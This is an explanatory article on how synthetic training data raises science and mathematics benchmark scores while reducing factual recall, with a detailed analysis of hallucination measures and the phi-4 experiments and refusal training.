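# Synthetic training data, higher STEM scores and more hallucination in language models

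## What synthetic data and hallucination are, and how each is measured

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this from training text. Synthetic data is training text that a language model or another program wrote, as opposed to organic data, which people wrote, such as web pages, books and forum posts. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

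Developers use synthetic data largely because it raises scores on tests of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Some of the resulting models answer hard science questions well and short factual questions badly. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft described in December 2024, scored 56.1% on a graduate-level science test and 3.0% on a test of obscure facts. A model like this knows few obscure facts, but whether it also makes more false statements depends on definitions that are easily confused.

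### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the developer passes a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token better. None of the text is labeled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling and matching parentheses with a pet's birthday. Errors in the first two disappear as models grow because they follow regular patterns. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can give it reliably only if the training text contained it and the model retained it.

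Post-training follows pretraining and turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, used about 8 billion, less than a thousandth as many. Two rounds of preference training followed, using pairs of a better and a worse answer. Despite using little text, post-training teaches a model how to respond to a user, including whether to guess or decline when it lacks a fact. Both pretraining and post-training use synthetic text, so a factual loss could in principle begin in either.

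### The kinds of synthetic data

In the oldest method, a model called the teacher writes a lesson, a dialogue or a set of exercises from a seed, which may be a topic, a question or a passage. The developer then trains another model, the student, on the result. Abdin and colleagues built 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, about 400 billion tokens in all. They cut web pages, books and code into passages, scored each passage for its factual and reasoning content, and had a model turn the best ones into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks. A model then criticised and revised the drafts. If the seed is a bare topic, every fact in the exercise comes from what the teacher learned in training, whereas a passage supplies some of the facts itself. An exercise on method may need few facts from the passage, however.

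Web rewrites stay closer to the source, because the teacher rephrases an existing page and most of the facts come from that page. Abdin and colleagues use them to help models produce facts, rather than to help them reason. They argue that if a fact appears only in the style of a web forum, a pretrained model will assign it a low probability in a chat, and that rewriting it in the style of a chat makes it easier for the model to produce there. They class web rewrites as synthetic data but count them separately in their experiments.

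In a third kind of synthetic data, people write the questions and a model writes the solutions. Many of the questions that Abdin and colleagues collected from public sources had no accurate solution, so they generated several answers to each and chose among them by majority vote. For some question sets, they also used agreement to gauge difficulty. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or ambiguous if none did. Agreement among a model's answers is decent evidence that a calculation is correct, but weaker evidence that a date is. Synthetic code was checked more strictly, by running it against tests.

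The last kind of synthetic data is reasoning traces distilled from a stronger model. The stronger model works through a problem at length, often with false starts and corrections, and a student model trains on both the working and the answer. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Distill Llama 70B, a Llama model, on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The problems are usually in mathematics, science or programming, so the traces contain a lot of problem-solving method and relatively few isolated facts.

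The amount of synthetic data in a model's training can be measured by distinct tokens or by share of training, and the two can differ widely because developers repeat some sources more than others. Purely synthetic text supplied 40% of phi-4's pretraining tokens, but it consisted of only 290 billion distinct tokens, each used nearly 14 times. Filtered web pages supplied 15% of the training from 1.3 trillion distinct tokens, each used little more than once. The web portion therefore had more than four times as many distinct tokens as the synthetic portion but made up less than half as much of the training.

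### Five tests

Most of the evidence on gains and losses comes from a handful of benchmarks, that is, fixed sets of questions with known answers.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the broadest of these benchmarks. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

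GPQA has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who have or are pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field get 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34% with more than half an hour of web access. GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of 198 questions. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, now archived, was 95.45% as of September 1, 2026, so the subset no longer separates the best models.

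MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The problems are not multiple-choice. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, allowing for equivalent ways of writing it. One of the easier problems is to count the different pairs of marbles that Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven.

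Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) designed TriviaQA as a reading test. It contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, with about six evidence documents per question. Developers of language models commonly leave out the documents and ask only the question. The score then measures factual recall, as the share of questions a model answers correctly from memory.

SimpleQA is a harder test of the same thing. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents its 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. About a third of the answers are dates. The question writers had to discard any question that all four OpenAI models they consulted answered correctly, so scores are low partly by design.

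### Why reasoning passes one test and fails another

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge retrieval from reasoning by how much a model must transform information to reach the answer. The paper treats the difference as a continuum. Two questions from the tests above lie near opposite ends of it.

An MMLU question in high-school mathematics asks how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The units are made up, and the question contains everything needed to answer it, since 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps. A SimpleQA question asks for the day, month and year in which the Recording Industry Association of America certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. The answer is October 23, 2018. A model could narrow down the year by reasoning that certification comes after release, but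 it could not derive the exact day from any scientific principle.

Most science questions require both factual knowledge and reasoning. A medical question in MMLU describes a patient with low calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which blood vessel the surgeon damaged. A model cannot work out the anatomy by reasoning alone, but many textbooks repeat it, and a model that has learned it can reason from there to the answer.

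The options also help. A model that can rule out two of four has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Sometimes a model can pick the right answer from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a version with ten options, where chance is 10%. GPQA's designers took explicit measures against such shortcuts, so the result does not carry over to GPQA directly. But scores still fell by more than 20% across the models tested when Chandak and colleagues removed the options from 126 GPQA Diamond questions that made sense without them. On SciQ, a science quiz, Wang and colleagues found that adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference, but accuracy dropped sharply when that phrase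 replaced the right answer. The models were relying in part on recognising the right answer, which they can't do on SimpleQA because it has no options.

If this account is right, extra reasoning should help more on reasoning tests than on knowledge tests, and it generally does. When Wang and colleagues prompted 16 models to work step by step, average scores on reasoning tests rose for 14 of them, a statistically significant change. Scores on knowledge tests rose for 9, which was not significant. Reasoning can also help with recall, perhaps by bringing out facts that a model holds but fails to produce at once. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that a cue to think step by step added 1.1 points on TriviaQA for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. This gain is small compared with the differences between models on SimpleQA.

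### Three outcomes and four measures

A factual question has three possible outcomes. The model answers correctly, answers wrongly, or abstains, which means that it declines or says that it does not know. Let C, W and A be the shares of questions with each outcome, so that

C + W + A = 1.

Researchers combine these shares in several ways:

- Error share = W
- Conditional hallucination rate = W / (W + A)
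- Precision = C / (C + W)
- SimpleQA F-score = 2C / (1 + C + W)

The error share is the chance that the model answers a test question wrongly. The conditional hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either answered wrongly or abstained from. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct. Wei and colleagues define the F-score as the harmonic mean of C and precision, and the formula above follows by substitution. The F-score is higher when a model knows more and when more of its attempted answers are correct, but a change in the score does not show which of the two changed.

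Sources use "hallucination" for different measures. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the error share. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 expert-level factual questions, uses "hallucination rate" for the conditional measure, with partly correct answers included in the denominator. Neither measure exactly matches the ordinary definition of a hallucination, a falsehood presented as fact. Under SimpleQA's rules, a wrong answer counts as wrong even if the model hedged it, so W includes some statements that the model marked as doubtful.

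OpenAI's comparison of two small reasoning models on SimpleQA shows how much the measures can differ. The first three rows are OpenAI's figures, and the others follow from the formulas.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (C) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong (W), the error share | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained (A) | 1% | 52% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |
| Precision | 24% | 46% |
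| F-score | 24% | 30% |

By factual recall the models are nearly equal, and o4-mini is slightly ahead. But o4-mini answered almost everything, and on the questions it did not get right it gave a false answer 99% of the time. The newer model gave one 33% of the time. Anyone who saw only the top row would take them for much the same model. (Equal scores need not mean exactly equal knowledge, either. A few of o4-mini's correct answers may be lucky guesses, and gpt-5-thinking-mini may have withheld some answers that it would have got right.)

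Since W + A is simply 1 − C, the error share is a product of two factors:

W = (1 − C) × conditional hallucination rate.

A model can therefore make more errors because it has learned fewer facts, because it attempts an answer more often when it lacks the correct one, or both. The OpenAI pair differ almost entirely in how often they attempt an answer in such cases. Wei and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini show the opposite case. GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, while GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% right and 90.5% wrong. Their conditional rates are nearly identical, at 98% and 99%, so the smaller model makes about 50% more errors because it has learned fewer facts.

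The separation also appears in other companies' models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about particular entities, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference description on 38.8% of questions. Llama abstained more, so it gave false answers on 30.0% of questions, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Greater knowledge also doesn't ensure a lower conditional rate. On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues measured 39% accuracy and an 81% conditional rate for GPT-5 at its high setting. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, had 16% accuracy and a 26% conditional rate.

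More thinking does not remove the need to abstain. According to a theorem in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), if a question has m equally likely candidate answers, then

C ≤ (I + log 2) / log m,

where I is the information about the right answer in the probabilities that the model has learned. Longer reasoning without new sources does not increase I. The bound is a loose one: for a birthday about which the model has no information, it permits about 12% where guessing would score 0.3%. Its consequence is still worth having. Since W = 1 − A − C, a ceiling on C puts a floor under W for any model that rarely abstains.

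How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and the same model may well guess more often without that instruction. Conditional rates are comparable only when the questions and the prompt are the same.

"This model knows less" and "this model hallucinates more" are therefore separate claims. A fall in C supports the first. TriviaQA scores, as developers usually report them, measure only C, so a drop after training on synthetic data does not show whether the model replaced the lost correct answers with false statements or with admissions of ignorance. Showing that a model hallucinates more requires counts of wrong answers and abstentions. Showing that it does so for some reason other than missing facts also requires a higher conditional rate.

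## The phi-4 experiments that measured gains and losses together

Microsoft has relied heavily on synthetic data to train Phi, its series of small language models, since 2023. The phi-4 report of December 2024 is the clearest early record of the trade-off between reasoning and recall, because it compares mathematics, coding and trivia scores for models trained on different mixtures of text. Two earlier Phi models had already shown parts of the pattern. All these models are old by 2026 standards, and their scores matter here only relative to one another.

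### Phi-1.5 and phi-3

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) described phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. To teach it common sense and general knowledge of the world, they chose 20,000 topics and used language models to generate about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on them, adding samples of web text to the prompts for variety. They combined this with 7 billion tokens from the training data of an earlier coding model, including 6 billion tokens of filtered code, which was the only text in the training set that was not synthetic.

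For comparison, Li and colleagues trained one model on filtered web data alone and another on a mixture of web, code and synthetic text. The web-only model solved fewer than 3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Phi-1.5 solved 40.2% and the mixed model 44.6%, both by writing code. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, the web-only model scored 47.8%, phi-1.5 47.6% and the mixed model 48.4%. Synthetic text therefore raised arithmetic scores greatly but barely changed scores on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues say arguably relies more on memorized knowledge than their other common-sense tests do. The comparison is rough, since the mixed model trained on twice as many tokens as phi-1.5. They did not include an open trivia test, and they listed hallucination among phi-1.5's faults without measuring it.

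*Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different recipe with two phases. The first used mostly web text, meant to teach general knowledge and language. The second combined a more heavily filtered part of that text with synthetic text, to teach logical reasoning and what the developers call niche skills. The developers also deliberately removed some facts, such as the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day, which they thought might be good training data for a very large model but took up capacity that a small one needed for reasoning.

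The developers acknowledged that phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, lacks the capacity to store much "factual knowledge", and pointed to its low score on TriviaQA. They suggested connecting it to a search engine. In their demonstration, the model answered a question about the 2026 Winter Olympics wrongly without search and correctly with it.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Phi-3-small has 7 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as phi-3-mini, yet it scored 58.1% on TriviaQA against phi-3-mini's 64.0%. Phi-3-medium has 14 billion and scored 73.9%, slightly below the 75.2% of Mistral 7B, a model half its size from another company. But phi-3-medium beat Mistral on MMLU, 78.0% to 61.7%. The choice of training text probably explains much of this pattern. But the developers both filtered the web text and added synthetic text, so we can't tell from phi-3 how much of the weakness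 on TriviaQA came from each.

### Dropping web pages altogether

Abdin and colleagues began work on phi-4 by asking whether it was better to repeat their synthetic text or to add web pages that the model had not seen. They took models of several sizes that had finished the first, web-heavy phase of training and continued training each in two ways. Both runs used the same number of tokens and the same distinct synthetic text. One run went through that text 4 times and the other 12 times, with new web pages making up the rest. The models trained on 12 passes scored higher on MMLU and showed no sign of overfitting.

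This result covers only MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In these experiments, Abdin and colleagues scored it by the probability the model gave each option, so the model never had to produce a fact unaided. All the models had also already been trained on a great deal of web text. The experiment therefore supports repetition as a way to raise MMLU scores, but has little bearing on trivia.

They then trained an experimental 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone, repeating each source more than 20 times. They trained a second model of the same size on equal shares of synthetic data and web rewrites, again with no original web pages. The table shows how the scores of both models, and of phi-4 before its context length was extended, differ from those of phi-3-medium, in percentage points. HumanEval and MBPP are tests of writing short Python programs, and ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice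 test of school science.

| | Synthetic only (13B) | Synthetic and web rewrites (13B) | Phi-4, final mixture (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +4.9 | +8.1 | +8.9 |
| GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 |
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 | +7.8 |
| MBPP | +5.0 | +7.6 | +6.8 |
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | +4.0 | +4.1 | +10.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 | −0.7 |

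The synthetic-only model matched or beat phi-3-medium on every benchmark except TriviaQA, where it scored 14.8 points lower. Phi-3-medium's published TriviaQA score was 73.9%. The phi-3 developers obtained it with five example questions in the prompt, while Abdin and colleagues used one, so the baseline was probably somewhat different. If it was close to 73.9%, the synthetic-only model answered about 59% of the questions correctly and the model with web rewrites about 66%.

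The second model also trained only on model-written text, but it lost about half as much on TriviaQA and gained more on MATH. Replacing half of the other synthetic text with web rewrites recovered 7 points on TriviaQA, which suggests that machine authorship itself doesn't destroy factual recall. Web rewrites probably carry over more facts from their source pages than exercises and reasoning tasks do. The results also show no sign that better mathematics requires worse recall, since both improved with the replacement.

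Even with half of its training devoted to web rewrites, the model scored 7.7 points lower than phi-3-medium, which was trained on original pages. One possible reason is narrower coverage, since the rewrites came from filtered pages and amounted to far fewer distinct tokens than the web text later used in phi-4. Another is that rewriting may drop details from the original page.

### Putting web pages back

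To choose a mixture for the full model, Abdin and colleagues trained smaller models of 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. They had found that mixtures generally ranked in the same order at 7 and 14 billion parameters, and in short and long runs. In every run, a quarter of the training tokens came from the same mix of code and acquired sources such as academic papers, books and forums. They varied the shares of synthetic text, web rewrites and filtered web pages in the other three quarters.

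The next table gives scores relative to the final mixture. A minus sign means the alternative was worse. The average covers the same eight tests as the table above.

| Mixture | MATH | MMLU | HumanEval | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all three | −5.4 | −3.3 | −1.2 | +3.3 | −2.2 |
| Mostly synthetic | +4.0 | +3.3 | −6.1 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| Synthetic and web rewrites | +1.2 | +0.6 | −1.2 | −3.7 | +0.4 |
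| Synthetic and web pages | −0.7 | −0.6 | −4.3 | +6.9 | 0.0 |

These runs are better evidence of a trade-off than the 13-billion-parameter models because they don't use an older model as the baseline. The model trained on a mixture of synthetic text and web pages scored 9.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 4.7 points lower on MATH than the model trained on the mostly synthetic mixture. Both models are the same size and were trained for the same number of tokens. Abdin and colleagues conclude that web data clearly helped only on TriviaQA.

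The mostly synthetic mixture scored lowest of the four on the coding benchmark HumanEval, whereas in the earlier experiment the synthetic-only 13-billion-parameter model had beaten phi-3-medium by 12.1 points. The earlier gain probably came from improvements in the synthetic data since phi-3 rather than from the absence of web pages.

The results for web rewrites also conflict. Rewrites recovered half of the trivia loss in the 13-billion-parameter models, but here the mixture with rewrites did slightly worse on TriviaQA than the mostly synthetic one. Perhaps the papers, books and forums in the fixed quarter already supplied many of the same facts, or perhaps 1 trillion tokens was too short a run for the benefit to appear. Part of the difference may also be chance, which is hard to judge because Abdin and colleagues give no margins of error. The results consistently show that original web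 pages help with trivia, but they differ on how well rewrites can replace them.

The two synthetic-heavy mixtures had slightly better average scores than the one Abdin and colleagues chose. They accepted the lower scores to include more knowledge-rich web pages, and noted that the gap largely closed in post-training. The final mixture was 40% synthetic text, 15% filtered web pages, 15% web rewrites, 20% code, some of it synthetic, and 10% acquired sources. Training went through the 290 billion tokens of rewrites about five times, the code between two and three times, and the acquired sources fewer than two times on average.

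The resulting model, shown in the last column of the first table, gained 8.9 points on MATH over phi-3-medium and lost 0.7 on TriviaQA. After further training to extend its context length, the TriviaQA loss was 1.5 points. Phi-4 therefore recalled trivia almost as well as its predecessor, even though more than half of its pretraining was on synthetic data, counting web rewrites. The large loss occurred in the experimental models trained without web pages, not in the phi-4 that Microsoft released.

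### The claim of increased hallucination

Abdin and colleagues write that models trained only on synthetic data "demonstrated increased hallucinations". They give no figure and don't say which test or comparison they mean. The TriviaQA scores are the only directly relevant numbers, and they count only correct answers.

The scores allow a guess at the missing numbers. Pretrained models of this kind seldom decline to answer. According to Abdin and colleagues, phi-4 would "almost never admit to ignorance" without special training. Each TriviaQA prompt also included an example question with its answer, which encourages the model to give an answer too. If the models attempted every question, wrong answers rose by the same 14.8 points that correct answers fell. On the rough baseline above, the share of wrong answers would have risen from about 26% to about 41%.

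That would be a large, real increase in hallucination, but missing facts would be enough to explain it. A model that attempts every question has a conditional hallucination rate of 100%, however many facts it has learned. The baseline would also be at 100%, so the rate could not rise. To show that synthetic data also made models more prone to invent things, the experiment would have had to include models that sometimes abstain, or count false statements in longer texts whose content is left to the model.

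Even the loss of facts has several possible causes, because the experimental models differed from phi-3-medium in more than the lack of web pages. Their synthetic data was an updated mixture with new sources, and if those sources focused more on reasoning than the old ones did, the change in synthetic text caused some of the trivia loss. The experimental models were also slightly smaller.

The heavy repetition is harder to interpret. A model trained on the same data 20 times sees far fewer distinct facts than one trained on new pages throughout, so the apparent effect of synthetic text could be due to the lack of variety. Training a model on an equally small collection of web pages, repeated as often, would settle this, but Abdin and colleagues do not report such a control. They do report that every score kept improving throughout training, so the model learned less trivia in the first place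 rather than forgetting it because of the repetition.

TriviaQA may also exaggerate how much web pages help, because some of its questions may appear on the web with their answers. Abdin and colleagues removed training text that overlapped with 20 tests, but TriviaQA is not on their list. If some questions remained in the web pages, models trained on those pages had in effect seen some of the test, and the true loss of knowledge would be smaller than the measured one. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and it is unlikely to account for most of a 10-point difference.

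When someone asks the released phi-4 "Who is X?", where X is a plausible name, it sometimes invents a biography. Abdin and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, not to synthetic data. They do attribute its trouble with formatting instructions partly to synthetic data that concentrated on question answering and reasoning. Size must limit how many biographies a model can store, but it can't explain why TriviaQA scores varied by more than 10 points between data mixtures, since the models in that experiment were all the same size. It also doesn't explain why a model makes up a biography instead of answering "I don't know."

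The report also includes one other test of unsupported statements. Microsoft's researchers had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, simulate conversations with each model and rate from 0 to 5 how closely the responses were based on information in the prompt. Phi-4 scored 4.62, slightly worse than phi-3-medium's 4.79. However, the test measures fidelity to the text in the prompt rather than recall, and the two models also differ in their post-training.

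### The released model's SimpleQA score

Phi-4 scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, compared with 7.6 for phi-3-medium and 5.4 for Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, an Alibaba model the same size as phi-4. That score is puzzling if phi-4 recalled trivia about as well as phi-3, but most of the drop seems to have occurred because Abdin and colleagues trained phi-4 to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. Readers have often taken the score as a measure of the harm done by synthetic data.

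During pretraining, phi-4's developers tried to get as much information into the model as possible, without teaching it where its knowledge ended. As a result, it played along with any question. They give the example of "Who is the 297th highest ranked tennis player?", for which the model would invent a plausible answer. They compare this to the improv comedy rule of accepting whatever a partner says and adding to it.

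To correct this in post-training, they started with trivia questions from collections such as TriviaQA and ran phi-4 on each one several times to estimate how often it answered correctly. For each question, they also had GPT-4o write a correct answer, a polite refusal, and an unanswerable variant of the question with its own refusal. One suggested variant of "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" changes the name to Edgar Greenwood. The variants had to sound like serious trivia so that the model could not recognise them by their silliness.

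Supervised fine-tuning trained phi-4 to give the correct answer to questions it had usually answered correctly, and to refuse both the questions it had usually answered wrongly and every unanswerable variant. Preference training then used pairs of responses in which one was marked as better. A correct answer was marked as better than a refusal if phi-4 had sometimes answered the question correctly, and a refusal as better than a wrong answer if it had sometimes answered wrongly. A question it had answered both ways could produce both pairs, which together rank a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. The pairs covered only the first five tokens of each response, which determine whether the model answers or declines.

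Reducing hallucination took little data. Examples of refusing questions the model couldn't answer, together with some safety examples, made up about 1% of the data in the first round of preference training and 5% in the second. Almost all of the new material was synthetic, so at this stage synthetic data helped reduce hallucination.

Abdin and colleagues found that phi-4 left more and more SimpleQA questions unattempted as post-training went on, and they describe the reduction in hallucinations as large. Its SimpleQA score also fell, from 3.7 after supervised fine-tuning to 3.0 at the end. The pretrained model had scored higher than Qwen's 5.4.

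They regard the lower score as better behaviour and give an example to show why. Suppose a model gets 6% of questions right and 94% wrong. After refusal training it gets 3% right, 3% wrong, and declines the other 94%. Its error share has fallen from 94% to 3%, and half of its attempted answers are now correct, where before about one in seventeen was. But the F-score, which is the figure in their results, goes down slightly:

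- Before: 2 × 0.06 / (1 + 0.06 + 0.94) = 6.0%
- After: 2 × 0.03 / (1 + 0.03 + 0.03) = 5.7%

The reason is that the F-score can reward guesses that are unlikely to be right. The score is F = 2C / (1 + C + W), where C and W are the shares of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly. If a model stops attempting questions it had been answering correctly with frequency p, its score falls whenever p is greater than F/2. For a model with a score of 6%, a guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 3% chance of being right. A model scoring 40% would need more than a 20% chance. So the F-score encourages the wildest guessing in the models that know least, and Abdin and colleagues are right that it is a poor guide at this level. OpenAI later made a similar but broader complaint, that scoreboards ranking models by accuracy reward guessing even though errors are worse than abstentions.

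The argument justifies the refusals, but it doesn't show that phi-4 kept all of its knowledge. The same formula sets limits on how many questions it got right. With F at 3.0%,

C = 0.015 × (1 + C + W),

and since C + W can't exceed 1, C must lie between about 1.5% and 3.0%. For phi-3-medium, with F at 7.6%, C must lie between about 4.0% and 7.6%. Phi-4 therefore answered at most about 130 of the 4,326 questions correctly, and phi-3-medium at least about 170. Faults in the test can't explain the gap. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of its questions are flawed, but both models faced the same ones.

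A score of 3.0 doesn't determine how many answers were wrong, because it is compatible with a W of nearly zero and with a W of 97%. The score therefore isn't evidence that phi-4 hallucinates a lot.

More than half of the drop from 7.6 to 3.0 arose in post-training, since the pretrained phi-4 scored above 5.4. A commenter's figure of 6.8 for the pretrained model would make it more than four fifths. On that figure, phi-4 before post-training would have scored only slightly below phi-3-medium, which fits the small difference on TriviaQA. Some of the correct answers lost in post-training were presumably lucky guesses, and others may have been facts that phi-4 held weakly and learned not to give.

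### Objections from users

Reaction to phi-4 was divided from the start. *Phi-4*, a post from the time of the announcement, attributes the model's high capability to its synthetic data. In *SimpleQA score*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user named frappuccino asked whether the factual score was really just 3.0. One respondent credited Microsoft with integrity for publishing the score, but complained that phi-4 had done much worse than smaller models on the respondent's own test of general knowledge.

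The longest criticism is phil111's *I Don't Understand This Model*. Between phi-3 and phi-4, the MMLU score rose from 78 to 85 while the SimpleQA score fell from 7.6 to 3. In phil111's view, Microsoft had overfitted the model to the tests by filtering out most popular knowledge to make room for the subjects MMLU covers. On a private test of very popular films, music, sport and television, phil111 found that phi-4 scored well below Llama 3 8B (69.7 out of 100) and Gemma 2 9B (69.1), and even below a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. When asked to write stories on such subjects, phi-4 reportedly turned a male celebrity into a woman because his first name is used for both men and women.

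Phi-4 never answered "I don't know" in phil111's tests, which typically asked for things like the six main characters of a television programme and the actors who played them. phil111 thinks the refusal training covered only obscure questions, so it did not teach the model to decline questions about famous subjects, even when it could not answer them correctly.

Other users disagreed with the objection. One thought it pointless to expect facts from a small language model. Another quoted a SimpleQA question about the size of a majority in a 1906 by-election at Bodmin and said that no model should waste capacity on such things. The same user cited the phi-4 report's passage on the F-score to defend the refusals, and asked phil111 to publish a test procedure if the results contradicted the report's. When another user asked to see some of the bad stories, phil111 replied that people would have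 to trust the description or try the model themselves.

The private test is weak evidence because nobody else can check its questions or grading. The complaint doesn't really conflict with the report, though, because SimpleQA consists mostly of obscure facts, and a model can learn to decline those while still inventing the cast of a television programme. Abdin and colleagues describe the refusal data as a remedy for simple settings, and their example of the invented biography shows that it was incomplete. Their method should in principle have covered popular questions too, because it taught the model to refuse questions it usually got wrong. But it started from short trivia questions, and a request for a list of characters or a story may look too different for the refusals to carry over, though neither side tested this.

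The charge of overfitting is less convincing. Phi-4 scored well on mathematics contests held after its training data had been collected, which familiarity with the test can't easily explain. MMLU has no comparable check, and Abdin and colleagues concede that their search for leaked test questions can miss paraphrases. On filtering, phil111 is at least partly right. The phi-3 developers deliberately removed football results, and for phi-4 Abdin and colleagues kept only a small fraction of the bulk web text. They noticed that their filters favoured scientific material and built a separate process to bring in more on the arts, history, travel and entertainment, but it is unknown how much that restored.

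There is also disagreement about why the model gave fewer correct answers after post-training. According to phil111, fine-tuning damages weakly held facts as well as teaching refusals. The evidence comes from other models: before fine-tuning, one correctly named a character in the film *Joe Versus the Volcano* as Dede, but a version trained extensively on code called her DoDo. This is a single case, and the explanation is speculative. Refusals and damage would both lower the share of correct answers, but researchers could distinguish them by making the released model answer every question and comparing it with the pretrained one. If the facts were still there, most of the missing correct answers would return.

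### Later Phi models

As of October 2026, no one, including Microsoft, appears to have published a replication of the experiments without web pages. An exact replication would need Microsoft's synthetic data. In a summary of phi-4's training data, Microsoft (2025) describes the data as an extension of what it used for phi-3 and gives the size only as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens of text.

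Phi-4-reasoning, the next prominent model in the series, doesn't fill the gap because it starts from phi-4 and keeps its pretraining mixture. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* describes fine-tuning phi-4 on worked solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using prompts chosen for a suitable level of difficulty. A second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also had a short period of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results, and it scored higher by reasoning at greater length. Both versions outperformed much larger open models on a range of reasoning tasks. Any difference in factual recall between these models and phi-4 must come from the additional training, not from the balance of web and synthetic text in phi-4's pretraining.

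## Why model-generated data raises STEM scores

In the phi-4 experiments, a mostly synthetic mixture did best at mathematics, and original web pages clearly helped only with trivia. Researchers offer three explanations for the gains: generated solutions may be easier to learn from, generated text may resemble the answers the model will later have to give, and developers can check much of the generated text and discard bad samples. Sceptics suspect that the data merely trains models for the tests.

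### Solutions written in order

A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, so the order of a text affects what the model can learn from it. Take the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8. A person who has already solved it might write:

x = 7, because expanding gives 3x − 6 = x + 8, and so 2x = 14.

A model that solves the equation as it goes along would write:

3x − 6 = x + 8, so 2x − 6 = 8, so 2x = 14, so x = 7.

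A student model training on the person's version has to predict the 7 straight after the question, before any working. Unless it can do the whole calculation at once, it can only learn which numbers tend to be answers. In the other version, the 7 comes after 2x = 14, so predicting it takes a single division, and each earlier line is also a small step from the one before.

Abdin and colleagues make this argument for phi-4. They point out that people often go back and edit a solution, whereas a model produces each token from the preceding ones, which makes its reasoning easier for another model to follow. They compare the effect to spoon-feeding. But they report no experiment that changes only the order of solutions.

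The nearest evidence comes from *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), in which Setlur, Garg and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The problems were similar to those in GSM8K and MATH. The error rate fell slowly as the number of problems, D, increased. It fell roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, so doubling the data removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

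They then had a fine-tuned model solve the same problems, kept the solutions with the right final answer, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. The small model's own solutions helped as much as doubling the data from the larger models. The advantage came partly from having up to four solutions per problem, but the small model's solutions still led to scores more than a percentage point higher when each problem had only one. The original model had also assigned them a higher probability than the larger models' solutions, which suggests that text is more useful when the student model can easily predict it. This differs somewhat from the argument about order, since GPT-4 also writes its solutions from beginning to end.

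### Text that resembles the answers

Abdin and colleagues favour chat-style rewrites of web pages because this format makes the facts easier for a model to produce in a chat, and they give the same reason for using synthetic data in general. For a mathematics test, the matching form of training data is a question followed by a worked solution and a clearly stated answer.

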